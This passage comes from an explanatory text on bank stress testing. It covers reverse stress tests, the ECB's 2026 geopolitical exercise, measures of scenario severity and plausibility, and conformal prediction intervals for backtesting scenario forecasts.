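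Valuing every scenario in full would take too long for an entire bank, so the researchers suggest using a simplified model to find the most likely scenarios and then running only those through the full model.

Many users need a path over several weeks instead of one set of moves. In *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, Sparviero and Viola (2025) start with a fall in one asset class over a chosen period and convert it to an equal move each day. They then find past days with a similar move and draw returns for all the assets around the average of those days. This method starts from a market move rather than a portfolio's loss, but an analyst can make the portfolio's own return the shocked series. The version that assumes normal distributions then gives the same answer as the formula for *z*\*.

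One of Sparviero and Viola's tests imposes an 11% fall in European government bonds over 58 trading days, to match conditions between August and October 2022. European shares rise by 12% in the median simulation, although in 5% of simulations they fall by 22% or more. Sparviero and Viola consider the rise consistent with the correlations in their five years of data. A risk manager has reason to be warier, because an 11% fall spread over 58 days is only 0.2% a day, so a search for similar days will find mostly ordinary ones. They recommend using longer periods, such as weeks, to reduce noise, but the weekly fall would still be only about 1%.

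They also tried reusing the past days themselves, without assuming any distribution. The simulated paths varied too little, because few days qualified and the computer kept drawing the same ones.

### Searching for the worst loss within a limit

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, limit how implausible the scenario may be and search for the worst loss within that limit. The limit is a Mahalanobis distance, *k*. For a linear portfolio, the worst loss is *k* times the standard deviation of the portfolio's loss. When *k* is 2.36, the fund's worst loss is £30 million, from the same falls as before. When *k* is 3, it is £38 million, with shares down 53% and bonds down 16%.

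Earlier researchers instead searched a region that held a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. The worst loss then depends on how many factors are in the model, a problem that fixing the radius of the region avoids. With two factors, the 95% region has a radius of 2.45 standard deviations and the fund's worst loss is £31 million. If the analyst adds eight factors unrelated to the fund, the radius grows to 4.28 and the worst loss rises to £54 million. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who hold the same foreign bonds. One uses 150 factors, and the other uses 310 because he divides each yield curve into more maturities. The manager with 310 factors gets a worst loss 1.4 times as large.

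The researchers tested their search on €1 million of loans to 100 borrowers, either in euros or in Swiss francs. They compared a scenario picked by hand, a 3% fall in GDP, with the worst scenario at the same distance of 5.42 standard deviations. These are the bank's expected profits on loans to the weaker borrowers:

| Currency of the loans | No shock | GDP falls 3% | Worst case at the same distance |
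|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Swiss francs | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |

The recession hardly affects the franc loans, but a much stronger franc increases what borrowers owe in euros, and many of them default. Profit then falls by about 11% of the value of the loans, more than the capital of 8% that the bank holds against them.

To decide what to hedge, the bank can apply each factor's worst-case move alone and see how much of the loss it explains. For scenarios within 4 standard deviations, the exchange rate alone explains 65% of the worst-case loss on these franc loans, and each other factor explains less than 1%. The remaining third arises only when the factors move together, so a bank that calculates market and credit losses separately and adds them up would miss it.

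The distances are only as reliable as the data used to calculate them. The worst case within 6 standard deviations was a rate of 1.19 francs per euro, which was 5.7 standard deviations from the model's expected rate a year ahead. By August 2011, less than two years after the article was published, the franc was stronger than that.

### When there are several answers

Franc loans behave like options that the bank has sold, so the most damaging direction for the franc can reverse when the search includes more extreme scenarios. For loans to the stronger borrowers, the worst case within 4 standard deviations is a weaker franc, which reduces the euro value of the bank's interest margin and lowers its profit to €13,859. The worst case within 6 standard deviations is a much stronger franc, which causes a loss of €135,203, so an analyst who searched only within 4 would hedge against the wrong move.

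Two different events can also cause the same loss. Suppose a bank has sold both call and put options on a share index, and would lose £30 million if the index fell 20% or rose 25%. At a volatility of 18%, these moves are 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations from the average. The fall is the most likely cause of the loss, but the rise is about 70% as likely, and a report that gave only the most likely cause would omit it. Software that improves a first guess step by step can also find only the fall or only the rise, depending on where it starts, so the analyst should run it from several starting points.

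Small variations on the 20% fall would not reveal the 25% rise either. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) examines such variations, but also collects every scenario that breaches the capital limit and is nearly as likely as the most likely breach. That wider set would include the rise.

### The ECB's 2026 exercise

No simple formula connects a war or a cyberattack to a large bank's capital, so supervisors reverse stress-testing a whole bank have to rely more on the bank's own models and judgement. Claudia Buch, head of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told European lawmakers in July 2025 that the next stress test would take this approach to geopolitical risk, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025). On 12 December, the ECB (2025) required each of 110 banks to identify the geopolitical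 events most relevant to it that could lower its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points.

For the invented bank, that means its CET1 ratio falls from 14.5% to 11.5%. If its risk-weighted assets stay at £60 billion, the bank has to lose £1.8 billion of capital. Its ordinary business earns £0.7 billion, so loan losses have to reach £2.5 billion, for example 1% of its mortgages and just over 5% of its business loans. Its staff then need an event that would plausibly cause those losses, and a path for the economy that leads from the event to the losses.

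The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the choice of 300 basis points. The median annual fall was around 225 to 250 basis points among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the 2008 crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The target is somewhat worse than a typical bad year but not a worst case, and the ECB calls it "conservative but not excessively severe". About 20% of the banks chose a higher target.

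The banks could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved, because the ECB thinks a prudent bank should not count on a rescue. But they could assume that central banks would change interest rates. This allowed very different scenarios, some with a recession and others with both a recession and high inflation, and with interest rates either rising or falling.

Each bank could name up to five triggers. Common choices were military conflicts, disrupted supply chains (including energy), sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. The specific conflicts banks mentioned most often were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the US, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. Most banks expected losses to come mainly through the real economy, as borrowers failed to repay. Lower interest income also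 commonly caused losses in their scenarios, especially where interest rates fell. Banks with large trading businesses lost fees and trading income.

Eighty-six banks listed cyberattacks among the operational problems their scenario could cause, and 57 ranked them first. But operational losses did not count towards the 300 basis points, so a bank could name a cyberattack as its main operational threat without estimating the effect on its capital.

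### When a bank needs an implausibly large shock

The banks needed shocks of very different sizes to reach the target. The ECB compared each bank's assumptions about GDP, inflation, unemployment and property prices in its home country with the historical record, and found some of them more extreme than it considered statistically plausible. It suggests that a bank may need such extreme assumptions because its assets are safe, or because its model responds too little to bad economic conditions.

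Suppose two banks are each the size of the invented bank. One bank's model takes £0.5 billion off capital for every 1% fall in GDP, so a 3.6% fall causes a £1.8 billion loss. The other bank's model takes off only £0.15 billion, so the same loss requires a 12% fall. The second bank looks much safer, and in an ordinary stress test with a 4% fall in GDP it would report a loss of only £0.6 billion. In a reverse test, someone who sees the 12% figure may ask why it takes so large a shock to cause the loss.

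A supervisor needs evidence from outside the model to tell whether the second bank is safe or its model is too insensitive. If GDP fell by 5% in an earlier recession and the bank lost £2 billion on a similar loan book, the model is too insensitive, because it implies a loss of only £0.75 billion. If the bank lost £0.7 billion, it may be safe. The supervisor can also compare the bank with others that make similar loans.

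The ECB found more direct signs of faulty models. At some banks, modelled loan losses responded far too strongly or too weakly to the economy, or fell when they should have risen. In other cases, there was no clear connection between the scenario and the loans most exposed to it. A bank with these problems can produce a scenario that reaches exactly 300 basis points but learn little from it about what would cause such a loss.

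### Depositors and rescue plans

Several banks projected a large loss of capital with hardly any loss of funding. The ECB measured funding with the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would expect to pay out in a month of stress. The minimum ratio is 100%. The median bank started at 186% and was still at 163% after a year of the crisis, although some banks fell below 100% in foreign currencies.

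The invented bank has about £18 billion of uninsured deposits from companies, which might withdraw their money after the bank announced its losses. If they withdrew half, the bank would need £9 billion at once, almost half of its £20 billion of cash and government bonds. If it had to sell bonds that had fallen in price, it would lose more capital, which could lead more depositors to withdraw their money. The ECB found that many banks' stress tests don't capture these connections well.

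The banks also listed what they would do to limit the damage. Many had the same plans:

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

Each action looks reasonable for one bank, but 44 of the 110 banks (40%) would be selling loans and other assets in the same crisis, and about 24 would be asking investors for capital. The ECB found some of the plans overly optimistic, such as selling loans at ambitious prices in a bad market. Investors made the same mistake in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, when they counted on loans that the banks would have refused. If half the banks stopped new lending, they would probably deepen the recession in their own scenarios. The ECB also criticised some banks for assuming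 that their balance sheets would keep growing through the crisis.

### The Strait of Hormuz

About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, as one of their triggers. The strait closed after war broke out on 28 February 2026, while the exercise was under way, so how much foresight their choice shows depends on when they made it.

The best evidence on timing comes from KPMG (2026), which reports that most banks had chosen their scenarios well before the fighting began. But the exercise was part of the banks' annual internal capital assessments, which they normally send to the ECB at the end of March. So most banks probably chose their scenarios before the closure and submitted them after it, and some may have added the strait to their scenarios in between. The ECB's results don't separate the banks that named the strait in January from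 any that named it in March.

However, *Crisis?*, a Risk.net article from June 2026, reports that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB had asked for the events that would hurt each bank most, not the most likely ones, so a bank that left out the strait didn't necessarily fail the exercise, and a bank that named it was not forecasting its closure.

The choice of channel may matter more than the choice of triggering event. KPMG says many banks modelled a sharp rise in energy costs that bankrupted companies and put people out of work, regardless of what caused the rise. This prepared them for part of what followed. But the war also cut supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms need, and few banks had enough data on their borrowers to work out which would run short.

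## Measuring severity and plausibility before anything happens

The ECB judged that some banks' reverse stress tests assumed implausibly extreme shocks by comparing those shocks with history, since it could not wait to see whether they occurred. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025), an article in an ECB bulletin, sets out several ways to make such comparisons. It applies them to the scenarios that the European Banking Authority (EBA) uses to test banks across the EU every few years. The 2023 scenario is the most severe on two of the measures, and the 2025 scenario is the most severe on two others.

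All these measures describe the economy in the scenario, not the banks' losses. Banks may lose little in a severe scenario if few of their loans are exposed to it, and a rise in interest rates can hurt the economy while increasing banks' income.

### Scoring a scenario against past recessions

The simplest measure comes from Durdu, Edge and Schwindt (2017), in *Measuring the Severity of Stress-Test Scenarios*, who devised it for the Federal Reserve's scenarios. The average of the mild US recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 scores 0, and the recession of 2007–09 scores 100. A straight line through those two points gives every other score, including scores above 100 or below 0. Here is an invented scenario in which US GDP falls 3.3% and unemployment rises from 5% to 9%:

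| | Scores 0 | Scores 100 | Scenario | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP | 0.6% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 75 |
| Rise in unemployment (points) | 1.9 | 5.1 | 4 | 66 |
| Peak unemployment | 6.9% | 9.9% | 9% | 70 |

The GDP score is (3.3 − 0.6) / (4.2 − 0.6), or 75%. The three scores average 70, so this recession is somewhat milder than that of 2007–09. House prices and financial markets have their own scales. A 16.3% fall in US shares scores 0 and a 47.6% fall scores 100, so the 57% fall in the Bank of England's 2025 scenario would score about 130.

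The index shows when scenarios are getting milder. Suppose a supervisor reuses the invented scenario a few years later, when unemployment has dropped to 4%. A four-point rise now takes it only to 8%, so the score for peak unemployment drops from 70 to 37 and the overall score drops to 59. Something similar happened to the Federal Reserve's scenarios between 2013 and 2015, when lower peak unemployment accounted for the whole decline in the score for GDP and unemployment. A Federal Reserve rule makes unemployment rise further in the scenario when it starts low. The rule began to take effect in 2016, and the scores for that year and the next were above the 2007–09 level. Durdu and colleagues favour making scenarios harsher in good times, because risks build up in the financial system then.

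Figueres and colleagues adapt the index to twelve euro area countries and more variables. They score both the worst level each variable reaches and its gap from the baseline. One version gives more weight to the variables that affected banks' capital most in past stress tests. If GDP scores 90, unemployment 60 and house prices 120, the plain average is 90, but putting 60% of the weight on house prices and 20% on each of the others raises it to 102.

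The scores depend heavily on the history used to set the scale. Suppose a 1% fall in GDP scores 0 in two countries and the worst fall on record scores 100, but that worst fall is 4% in one country and 10% in the other. A scenario with a 5% fall scores 133 in the first country and 44 in the second. A moderate recession therefore gets a high severity score in a country with a calm past. The index also doesn't measure how long the damage lasts, so unemployment of 9% for one quarter scores the same as 9% for three years.

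### Whether the moves fit together

An average of separate scores also can't detect a scenario whose parts don't belong together, such as a deep recession with no rise in unemployment. The Mahalanobis distance, used in reverse stress testing, is the simplest measure that can, because it accounts for correlations between variables.

Suppose GDP growth and the change in unemployment have a correlation of −0.8, and a scenario puts GDP growth two standard deviations below its average. The distance then depends on what unemployment does relative to its own average:

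| Change in unemployment | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1.6 standard deviations above average | 2.0 |
| 2 above | 2.1 |
| Average | 3.3 |
| 2 below | 6.3 |

A milder scenario can be less plausible. The version with an average change in unemployment would get a lower severity score than the version with a large rise, but it is about 28 times less likely under a normal distribution. The most plausible change is the conditional mean, 1.6 standard deviations, which adds nothing to the distance of the GDP fall alone. Breuer and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of distributions, a scenario that fixes some variables is most plausible when the analyst sets the rest to their conditional means.

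The distance is calculated from fixed correlations, so it can't be used to judge a scenario in which the correlations change. According to *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025), such scenarios are unlikely to have a universal measure of plausibility, because the result depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of risk factors.

### The biased coin

EBA scenarios run for three years, so a measure of their plausibility has to assess the whole path. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) does this using the shocks that a vector autoregression would need to produce the path. Each shock usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The further the distribution required by the scenario is from the usual one, the less plausible the scenario.

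They measure the gap with relative entropy, the same quantity that entropy pooling minimises. For a single shock whose average moves to μ and whose standard deviation becomes σ, it is:

*z* = ½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For several independent shocks, the analyst adds up the values of *z*. The total means little to most people, so Antolin-Diaz and colleagues convert it into the bias of a coin. If the scenario involves *N* shocks (the number of variables times the number of periods), they imagine *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The relative entropy between a fair coin and this one is −(*N*/2) × ln(4*q*(1 − *q*)). Setting that equal to *z* and solving for *q* gives the divergence metric:

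*q* = ½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−2*z*/*N*)))

A value of 0.5 means the scenario requires no change to the shocks, and values near 1 mean it requires a very large change. Suppose there is one shock, and the scenario moves its average by one standard deviation without changing its spread. Then *z* is ½ and *N* is 1, so *q* = ½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−1))) = ½ (1 + 0.795), or about 0.90.

When only the averages move, *z* is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the shocks from zero. The metric is then the same distance, averaged over the shocks and squeezed onto a scale from 0.5 to 1. This makes it possible to convert a published value back into a typical shift per shock, √(−ln(4*q*(1 − *q*))). Figueres and colleagues report these values for the euro area, and the last column is the conversion:

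| EBA scenario | Divergence metric | Typical shift per shock (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 2023 | about 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 2025 | about 0.90 | 1.01 |

The model has eight variables for each country, including GDP, prices, unemployment, interest rates, house prices and share prices. The researchers first adjust the shocks so that the model reproduces the official baseline, then measure how much further the shocks must move to produce the adverse scenario. Without the first step, the metric would also include any difference between the model's own forecast and the official baseline. The 2021 scenario scored slightly higher than the 2020 one.

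The metric is not a probability, so a value of 0.90 does not mean a 10% chance. With eight variables and twelve quarters there are 96 shocks, and 0.90 could mean that all 96 are about one standard deviation in size or that a single shock is ten standard deviations, which would practically never happen under a normal distribution. The metric also gives the same value for a boom as for a slump if the shocks are equally large, so it measures severity only when the analyst already knows that the scenario is bad.

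The metric also depends on how precisely the scenario fixes the path. If the single shock in the example moves by one standard deviation, *q* is 0.90 with the normal spread and almost 1 with a tenth of that spread, although the average outcome is no worse. In one of the original examples, the Federal Reserve cuts its interest rate to 1% and holds it there for two years. There, *q* is 1 if the path is exact and 0.83 with the usual uncertainty around it. A reviewer comparing two scenarios should therefore check that the analyst allowed for the same kind of uncertainty in both.

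Antolin-Diaz and colleagues describe that 0.83 as "unlikely but not completely implausible". Figueres and colleagues cite it to support their view that the EU values are reasonable, and suggest about 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a scenario meant to be severe but plausible. The 0.83 is weak support, because it comes from an interest-rate scenario in a different model of a different economy. They don't suggest a maximum, so supervisors can't yet use the metric to tell when a scenario has become too extreme, and it is more useful for comparing scenarios.

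### Growth-at-risk

The divergence metric compares a scenario with the usual range of shocks, but recessions are more likely and deeper when the financial system is already under strain. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) estimates how the whole range of possible US growth depends on current growth and an index of 105 financial indicators.

They used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile instead of the average. For the 5th percentile, the method penalises an outcome below the line 19 times as heavily as one the same distance above it, so about one outcome in twenty falls below the fitted line. Repeating this for other percentiles outlines the whole distribution.

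When financial conditions worsened, the low percentiles fell sharply but the high ones hardly moved, because the median fell while the distribution widened. If the median drops by two points and the 5th and 95th percentiles each move two points further from it, the 5th percentile falls by four points and the 95th stays where it was. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, found a similar asymmetry in 11 advanced economies and called the 5th percentile growth-at-risk, by analogy with value-at-risk.

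An analyst can use these percentiles to measure how far into the tail a scenario goes. Here are two invented scenarios, one for a calm financial system and one for a system under stress:

| Growth over the period | Calm | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | −1.5% | −3% |
| 10th percentile | −3% | −5.5% |
| 5th percentile | −4.5% | −8% |
| Scenario | −4% | −5% |

GDP falls further in the second scenario, but the first is more severe by the growth-at-risk measure. The first is between the 5th and 10th percentiles for its conditions, and the second is between the 10th and 20th.

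### Why the 2023 and 2025 scenarios change places

Figueres and colleagues found the same reversal in the EBA scenarios. They built a financial stress index from 13 indicators, calculated how it would move under each scenario, and used that to estimate the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles of euro area GDP. The 2023 scenario started from the high financial stress of 2022, so its lower tail was wide. The 2025 scenario started from the relative calm of 2024, so its lower tail was narrower, and its GDP path went deeper into that tail. The 2025 scenario is therefore more severe by growth-at-risk, but the 2023 scenario is slightly more severe by the divergence metric (about 0.93, against 0.90 for 2025).

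Figueres and colleagues attribute this to the difference in starting conditions, which is probably a large part of the answer. The vector autoregression has fat-tailed shocks, but their distribution doesn't widen when financial stress is high. Another possible reason is that the divergence metric depends on eight variables and growth-at-risk only on GDP, so an unusual path for interest rates or inflation could raise the divergence metric without affecting growth-at-risk.

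A fourth measure also ranks the 2025 scenario first. It uses an indicator of slow-moving risks such as rapid credit growth. In the model, the same shocks cause a deeper recession when this indicator is high, and it was higher in 2021 and 2023 than in 2025. Figueres and colleagues applied the shocks needed for the 2025 scenario at those earlier levels of risk. They estimate that GDP would have fallen 0.9 percentage points further than in the actual 2023 scenario and 3 points further than in the 2021 scenario.

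Which ranking to use depends on the question. A supervisor who wants to know how hard the recession would be on borrowers should look at the fall in GDP and the historical index. Growth-at-risk is better for judging how unlikely such a recession was at the time.

Using growth-at-risk to set the severity of a scenario would be risky. If a supervisor always chose the 5th percentile, then with the invented numbers banks would have to survive an 8% fall in GDP when the system was already under stress, but only a 4.5% fall when it was calm. The Federal Reserve's rule on unemployment works the opposite way. The scenario would also be mildest at a bad time, since *Vulnerable Growth* finds that low volatility tends to come before bad outcomes for growth.

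The percentiles are uncertain too. The euro area estimates use 100 quarters of data, from 2000 to 2024, so only about five observations lie below the 5th percentile. Most of them are probably from 2008–09 and the pandemic.

### When the model lacks the mechanism

All these measures rely on a model fitted to the past, which is the main objection to them. A scenario that describes a real danger will look implausible if the danger works through a mechanism that is rare in the data or missing from the model.

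For example, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues took the paths of US GDP and unemployment from the Federal Reserve's 2019 "adverse" scenario and varied the cause of the recession. The divergence metric was 0.68 when they ruled out a financial shock and 0.86 when a financial shock was the cause, although GDP and unemployment followed the same paths. The researchers attribute the difference to the rarity of financial recessions in their data, which start in 1966. But the financial recession did much more damage to share prices, credit spreads and bank profits, so a bank that rejected every scenario above 0.8 would discard the more damaging version.

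Part of the gap may be arithmetic. A scenario that allows only one kind of shock needs a larger shock to produce the same outcome than a scenario that combines several kinds. In the earlier oil example, a 20% price rise required a sum of squares of 4 with supply and demand shocks together, but 6.25 with a supply shock alone. The metric would therefore be higher for the supply disruption even if such disruptions were common.

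A missing mechanism can distort the metric more. Suppose a credit shock of one standard deviation lowers GDP by 0.5%, and the scenario has GDP falling by 5%. In a linear model, that takes a shock of ten standard deviations, which gives an extreme metric of 0.90 with 96 shocks. Now suppose forced sales multiply the effect of the shock by five, as they multiplied the fall in bond prices earlier when investors were short of cash. A shock of two standard deviations then produces the same recession, and the metric is only 0.60, which is fairly ordinary.

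Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, raise a related problem with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which its staff mostly use in linear form. A large enough shock can produce a deep recession in the model, but because the model lacks forced sales and bank runs, the shock may also move inflation and interest rates in ways that make no sense together. A joint measure would then correctly rate that path as implausible but understate how plausible the crisis itself is.

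Another weakness of the Mahalanobis distance is that it uses only averages and covariances. Deo found with the Gaussian copula that a model can get these right and still get extreme combinations wrong, so the distance can rate the less plausible of two combinations as the more plausible.

An analyst who suspects a missing mechanism can report the metric with and without that mechanism. But assuming a large enough multiplier can make a scenario look plausible, so the multiplier needs separate evidence, such as data on what investors own and how much they have borrowed.

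### Catching drift, gaps and mistakes

The objection is strongest when someone uses a measure to reject a scenario, and matters less when the aim is to find mistakes. If GDP collapses in a scenario but unemployment doesn't change, a large Mahalanobis distance should prompt the reviewer to ask why. The author may have a good reason, such as a government scheme that pays companies to keep their workers, or may have forgotten to fill in the unemployment column.

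The measures can also show whether scenarios are getting milder over time, as the Federal Reserve's did until 2015. Even an imperfect scale can show this if it stays the same. The historical index's scale stays the same if the analyst keeps the anchors fixed, but Figueres and colleagues re-estimate the vector autoregression with the latest data for each exercise. If shocks were 20% more volatile in a later version of the model, the typical shift for the 2023 scenario would fall from 1.16 to 0.97 standard deviations and its divergence metric from 0.93 to 0.89, just below the value for 2025. It would be safer to compare years by scoring every scenario with the same version of the model, and then repeating the comparison with another version.

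A third use is to check whether a set of scenarios leaves out part of the range of possible outcomes. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues test this on the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007, as the recession was beginning. The staff's central forecast was 1.3% growth in 2008. Of their seven alternative scenarios for the US economy, the worst was a credit crunch in which GDP shrank by 0.4%, and the next worst had growth of 0.9%.

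The researchers turn each scenario into a distribution by centring the baseline's distribution on the scenario's growth rate. They then look for the weights that make the mixture of scenarios as close as possible to a reference distribution from another source. If even the best mixture is a poor match, some outcomes are missing from the set. They used two references that were available at the time:

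| Reference distribution | Chance of negative growth | Weight on the credit crunch | What the scenarios lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff | 25% | 24% | Severe recessions |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 7% | 1% | Strong growth |

The best mixture of the December 2007 scenarios scored 69% against the New York Fed's distribution, where 100% is a perfect match. The December 2018 scenarios scored 96%, though against a statistical distribution that the New York Fed first published several years later. The check would therefore have shown in December 2007 that the scenarios were too mild, without any knowledge of what happened in 2008.

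But it would have shown this only to someone who chose the right reference. Staff who relied on the survey would have concluded that their scenarios were too pessimistic and might have added a more optimistic one. The match with the survey was slightly better, at 75%, because the survey gave very little probability to the recessions missing from the scenarios.

The New York Fed dealt with Wall Street firms every day and supervised the largest banks, so its staff could see strains in lending markets that had not yet reached the economic data. They based their distribution on judgement rather than a statistical model fitted to past growth. A team checking its own scenarios should include at least one reference from people who can see the balance sheets, and examine where the mismatch lies before how large it is.

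## Testing scenario forecasts against market outcomes

A bank that estimates its loss from a 40% fall in shares may wait decades to find out whether the estimate was right. In the meantime, it can run a daily test that Cai and colleagues propose. The bank reruns yesterday's forecast using the market moves that then occurred, such as a 1.2% fall in shares and a two-point rise in implied volatility, and compares the predicted gain or loss with the actual one.

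The forecaster doesn't have to predict the market moves, so a good record supports only the estimate of losses given those moves. It is not evidence that the trigger is likely or that markets would respond as the scenario specifies.

The test also needs factors whose movements the bank can observe. If a scenario stresses a factor that exists only inside a statistical model, the bank has to use a proxy, such as average implied volatility. Because portfolios change, the bank recalculates past gains as if it had always held today's positions.

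If a bank forecasts a loss of $4 and loses $9, it's hard to know whether a $5 error is unusual. A prediction interval makes this easier to judge by giving a range of expected results. If the bank publishes a 90% interval every day, about 90% of the results should fall inside. Cai and colleagues give two ways to build these intervals.

### Widening the interval after a miss

Adaptive conformal scenario analysis (ACSA) starts from any model that can estimate percentiles of the gain. A 90% interval would normally run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the model is overconfident, too many results fall outside, so ACSA changes which percentiles it asks for. It keeps a working miss rate, initially 10%, and updates it every day:

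new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 if not. In the main experiments γ is 0.005. A miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, from 10% to 9.55%, so the next interval runs from roughly the 4.8th to the 95.2nd percentile. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 points. The rate holds steady only if nine hits occur for every miss, which is 90% coverage.

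Cai and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target whatever the market does, even if the model is wrong. With these settings, the gap between coverage and target after *T* days is at most 181/*T*. This limit is 4.5 percentage points after 4,000 days, but 72 points after one year of 250 days, which guarantees almost nothing. It takes 18,100 days, or about 72 years, to fall to one point. Coverage usually gets close to the target much sooner than this worst case.

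The guarantee holds even for useless models. Suppose a model predicts the same gain every day, whatever the scenario and percentile. Its intervals have no width and always miss the outcome until the working rate drops to zero. ACSA then gives an interval of unlimited width, which always contains the outcome. Over time, this alternation produces exactly the right coverage, so a reviewer also has to check the width of the intervals.

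### Weighting past days by similarity

Kernel scenario analysis (KSA) looks for past days that resemble the scenario:

1. Describe each past day by its moves in the stressed factors and by the state of the market the evening before, such as the level of volatility.
2. Calculate each day's surprise, which is the actual gain minus the gain that a model would have predicted from those moves.
3. Give each day a weight of e^(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *d* is its distance from the scenario in standard deviations and *h* sets how quickly the weight fades.
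4. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the weighted surprises, and add them to the predicted gain for the scenario.

With *h* = 1, a day that matches the scenario exactly has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 at a distance of one standard deviation, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. If the model predicts a loss of $12 and the weighted surprises run from −$6 to +$4, the interval is a loss of $8 to $18.

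A smaller *h* restricts the data to very similar days but leaves fewer of them. Cai and colleagues select *h* automatically from five values, using the one that would have given the most accurate coverage so far.

KSA is meant to give correct coverage in each scenario, not just on average. This requires relationships that stay stable over time and enough past days similar to the scenario. Each feature added to the scenario's description makes the second requirement harder to meet. Under the more favourable of the paper's two sets of assumptions, halving the coverage error takes about 16 times as many days with two features and about 128 times as many with five.

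Predicted average gains, unlike percentiles, add up across securities, so a bank using KSA can combine its existing predictions when its portfolio changes. With ACSA, the bank usually has to retrain its model.

### The S&P 500 option experiments

Cai and colleagues tried both methods on a portfolio that holds $100 of put options on the S&P 500, has sold call options, and uses a position in the index to cancel its exposure to small market moves. They simulated 6,000 days from a four-factor model fitted to data from January 2006 to August 2013. They used the first 2,000 days for training and the rest to test 90% intervals.

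They also calculated an interval score, for which lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is 5% of the interval's width, plus the distance from the result to the nearest end of the interval if the result falls outside it. An interval from −$10 to $10 scores $1 on a day when it contains the result and $7 on a day when the portfolio loses $16.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
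|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, known only in a simulation | 90.0% | $27.2 | 1.72 |
| Percentiles of all past gains | 99.8% | $163.4 | 8.17 |
| Standard stress test plus its past errors | 92.1% | $53.4 | 2.98 |
| ACSA with a linear model | 89.8% | $30.7 | 2.27 |
| ACSA with a neural network | 89.9% | $28.5 | 1.89 |
| KSA with all three volatility factors | 90.0% | $28.0 | 1.75 |
| KSA with one volatility factor | 92.6% | $37.4 | 1.92 |

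The two ACSA versions have nearly the same coverage, but the linear one scores clearly worse. Width accounts for only a small part of the gap. The rest comes from the misses, which add about 0.73 to the linear version's score and 0.46 to the neural network's, so the linear version's misses were larger. Counting misses alone would have made the two look about equal.

The researchers also examined the trader's portfolio from the earlier example, which looks safe in the risk managers' table because it bets on a volatility factor they don't stress. On one test day, with no change in the stressed factors, the ACSA interval ran from −$6.2 to $10.5 for this portfolio and from −$0.9 to −$0.3 for the comparison portfolio. The KSA intervals for the two portfolios also differed, but by less. Risk managers can therefore treat a wide interval as a possible sign of a factor they don't know about, provided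 that factor has moved the portfolio's value in the past.

### Average coverage can hide bad days

Suppose one day in fifty is extreme. If a 90% interval contains the result on 91.4% of ordinary days and only 20% of extreme ones, its overall coverage is 90%. The bank would pass the test even though its intervals usually missed the result on extreme days, which matter most.

This happened to some extent in the sold call option example, where ACSA used a model that badly underestimated random noise. The target was 50% coverage, but the uncorrected model's coverage was between 2% and 19%, depending on the scenario. ACSA's average coverage was close to the target, but its coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 25% to 69%. KSA's coverage stayed between 40% and 53%, partly because its starting prediction was the true average gain.

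KSA did less well on the trader's portfolio. In the earlier scenario with a true average loss of $20.47, the 90% KSA interval runs from a loss of $13.0 to a gain of $4.8, which excludes that average. The scenario combines a rise in the index with a fall in the first volatility factor. Each move is only about one standard deviation, but in the simulation the two nearly always move in the same direction, so by the paper's parameters the combination is about six standard deviations from normal. KSA therefore had no similar days to estimate the loss from.

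ACSA can keep separate working rates for ordinary and extreme scenarios, so a run of quiet days no longer narrows the intervals for extreme ones. The guarantee then depends on the number of days in each group. With 40 extreme days, the limit of 181/*T* is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

### How little a year of misses proves

Supervisors have long judged banks' value-at-risk models by counting the days when losses exceed the model's limit. The rules published by the Bank for International Settlements use 250 days of results. At a 99% limit, a correct model should have two or three such days. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, where the results don't suggest a problem. Five or more raise questions about the model and can increase the bank's capital requirement.

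A table from the BIS gives the chances of each outcome if the days are independent:

| True miss rate | Four or fewer misses | Five or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 97.3% |

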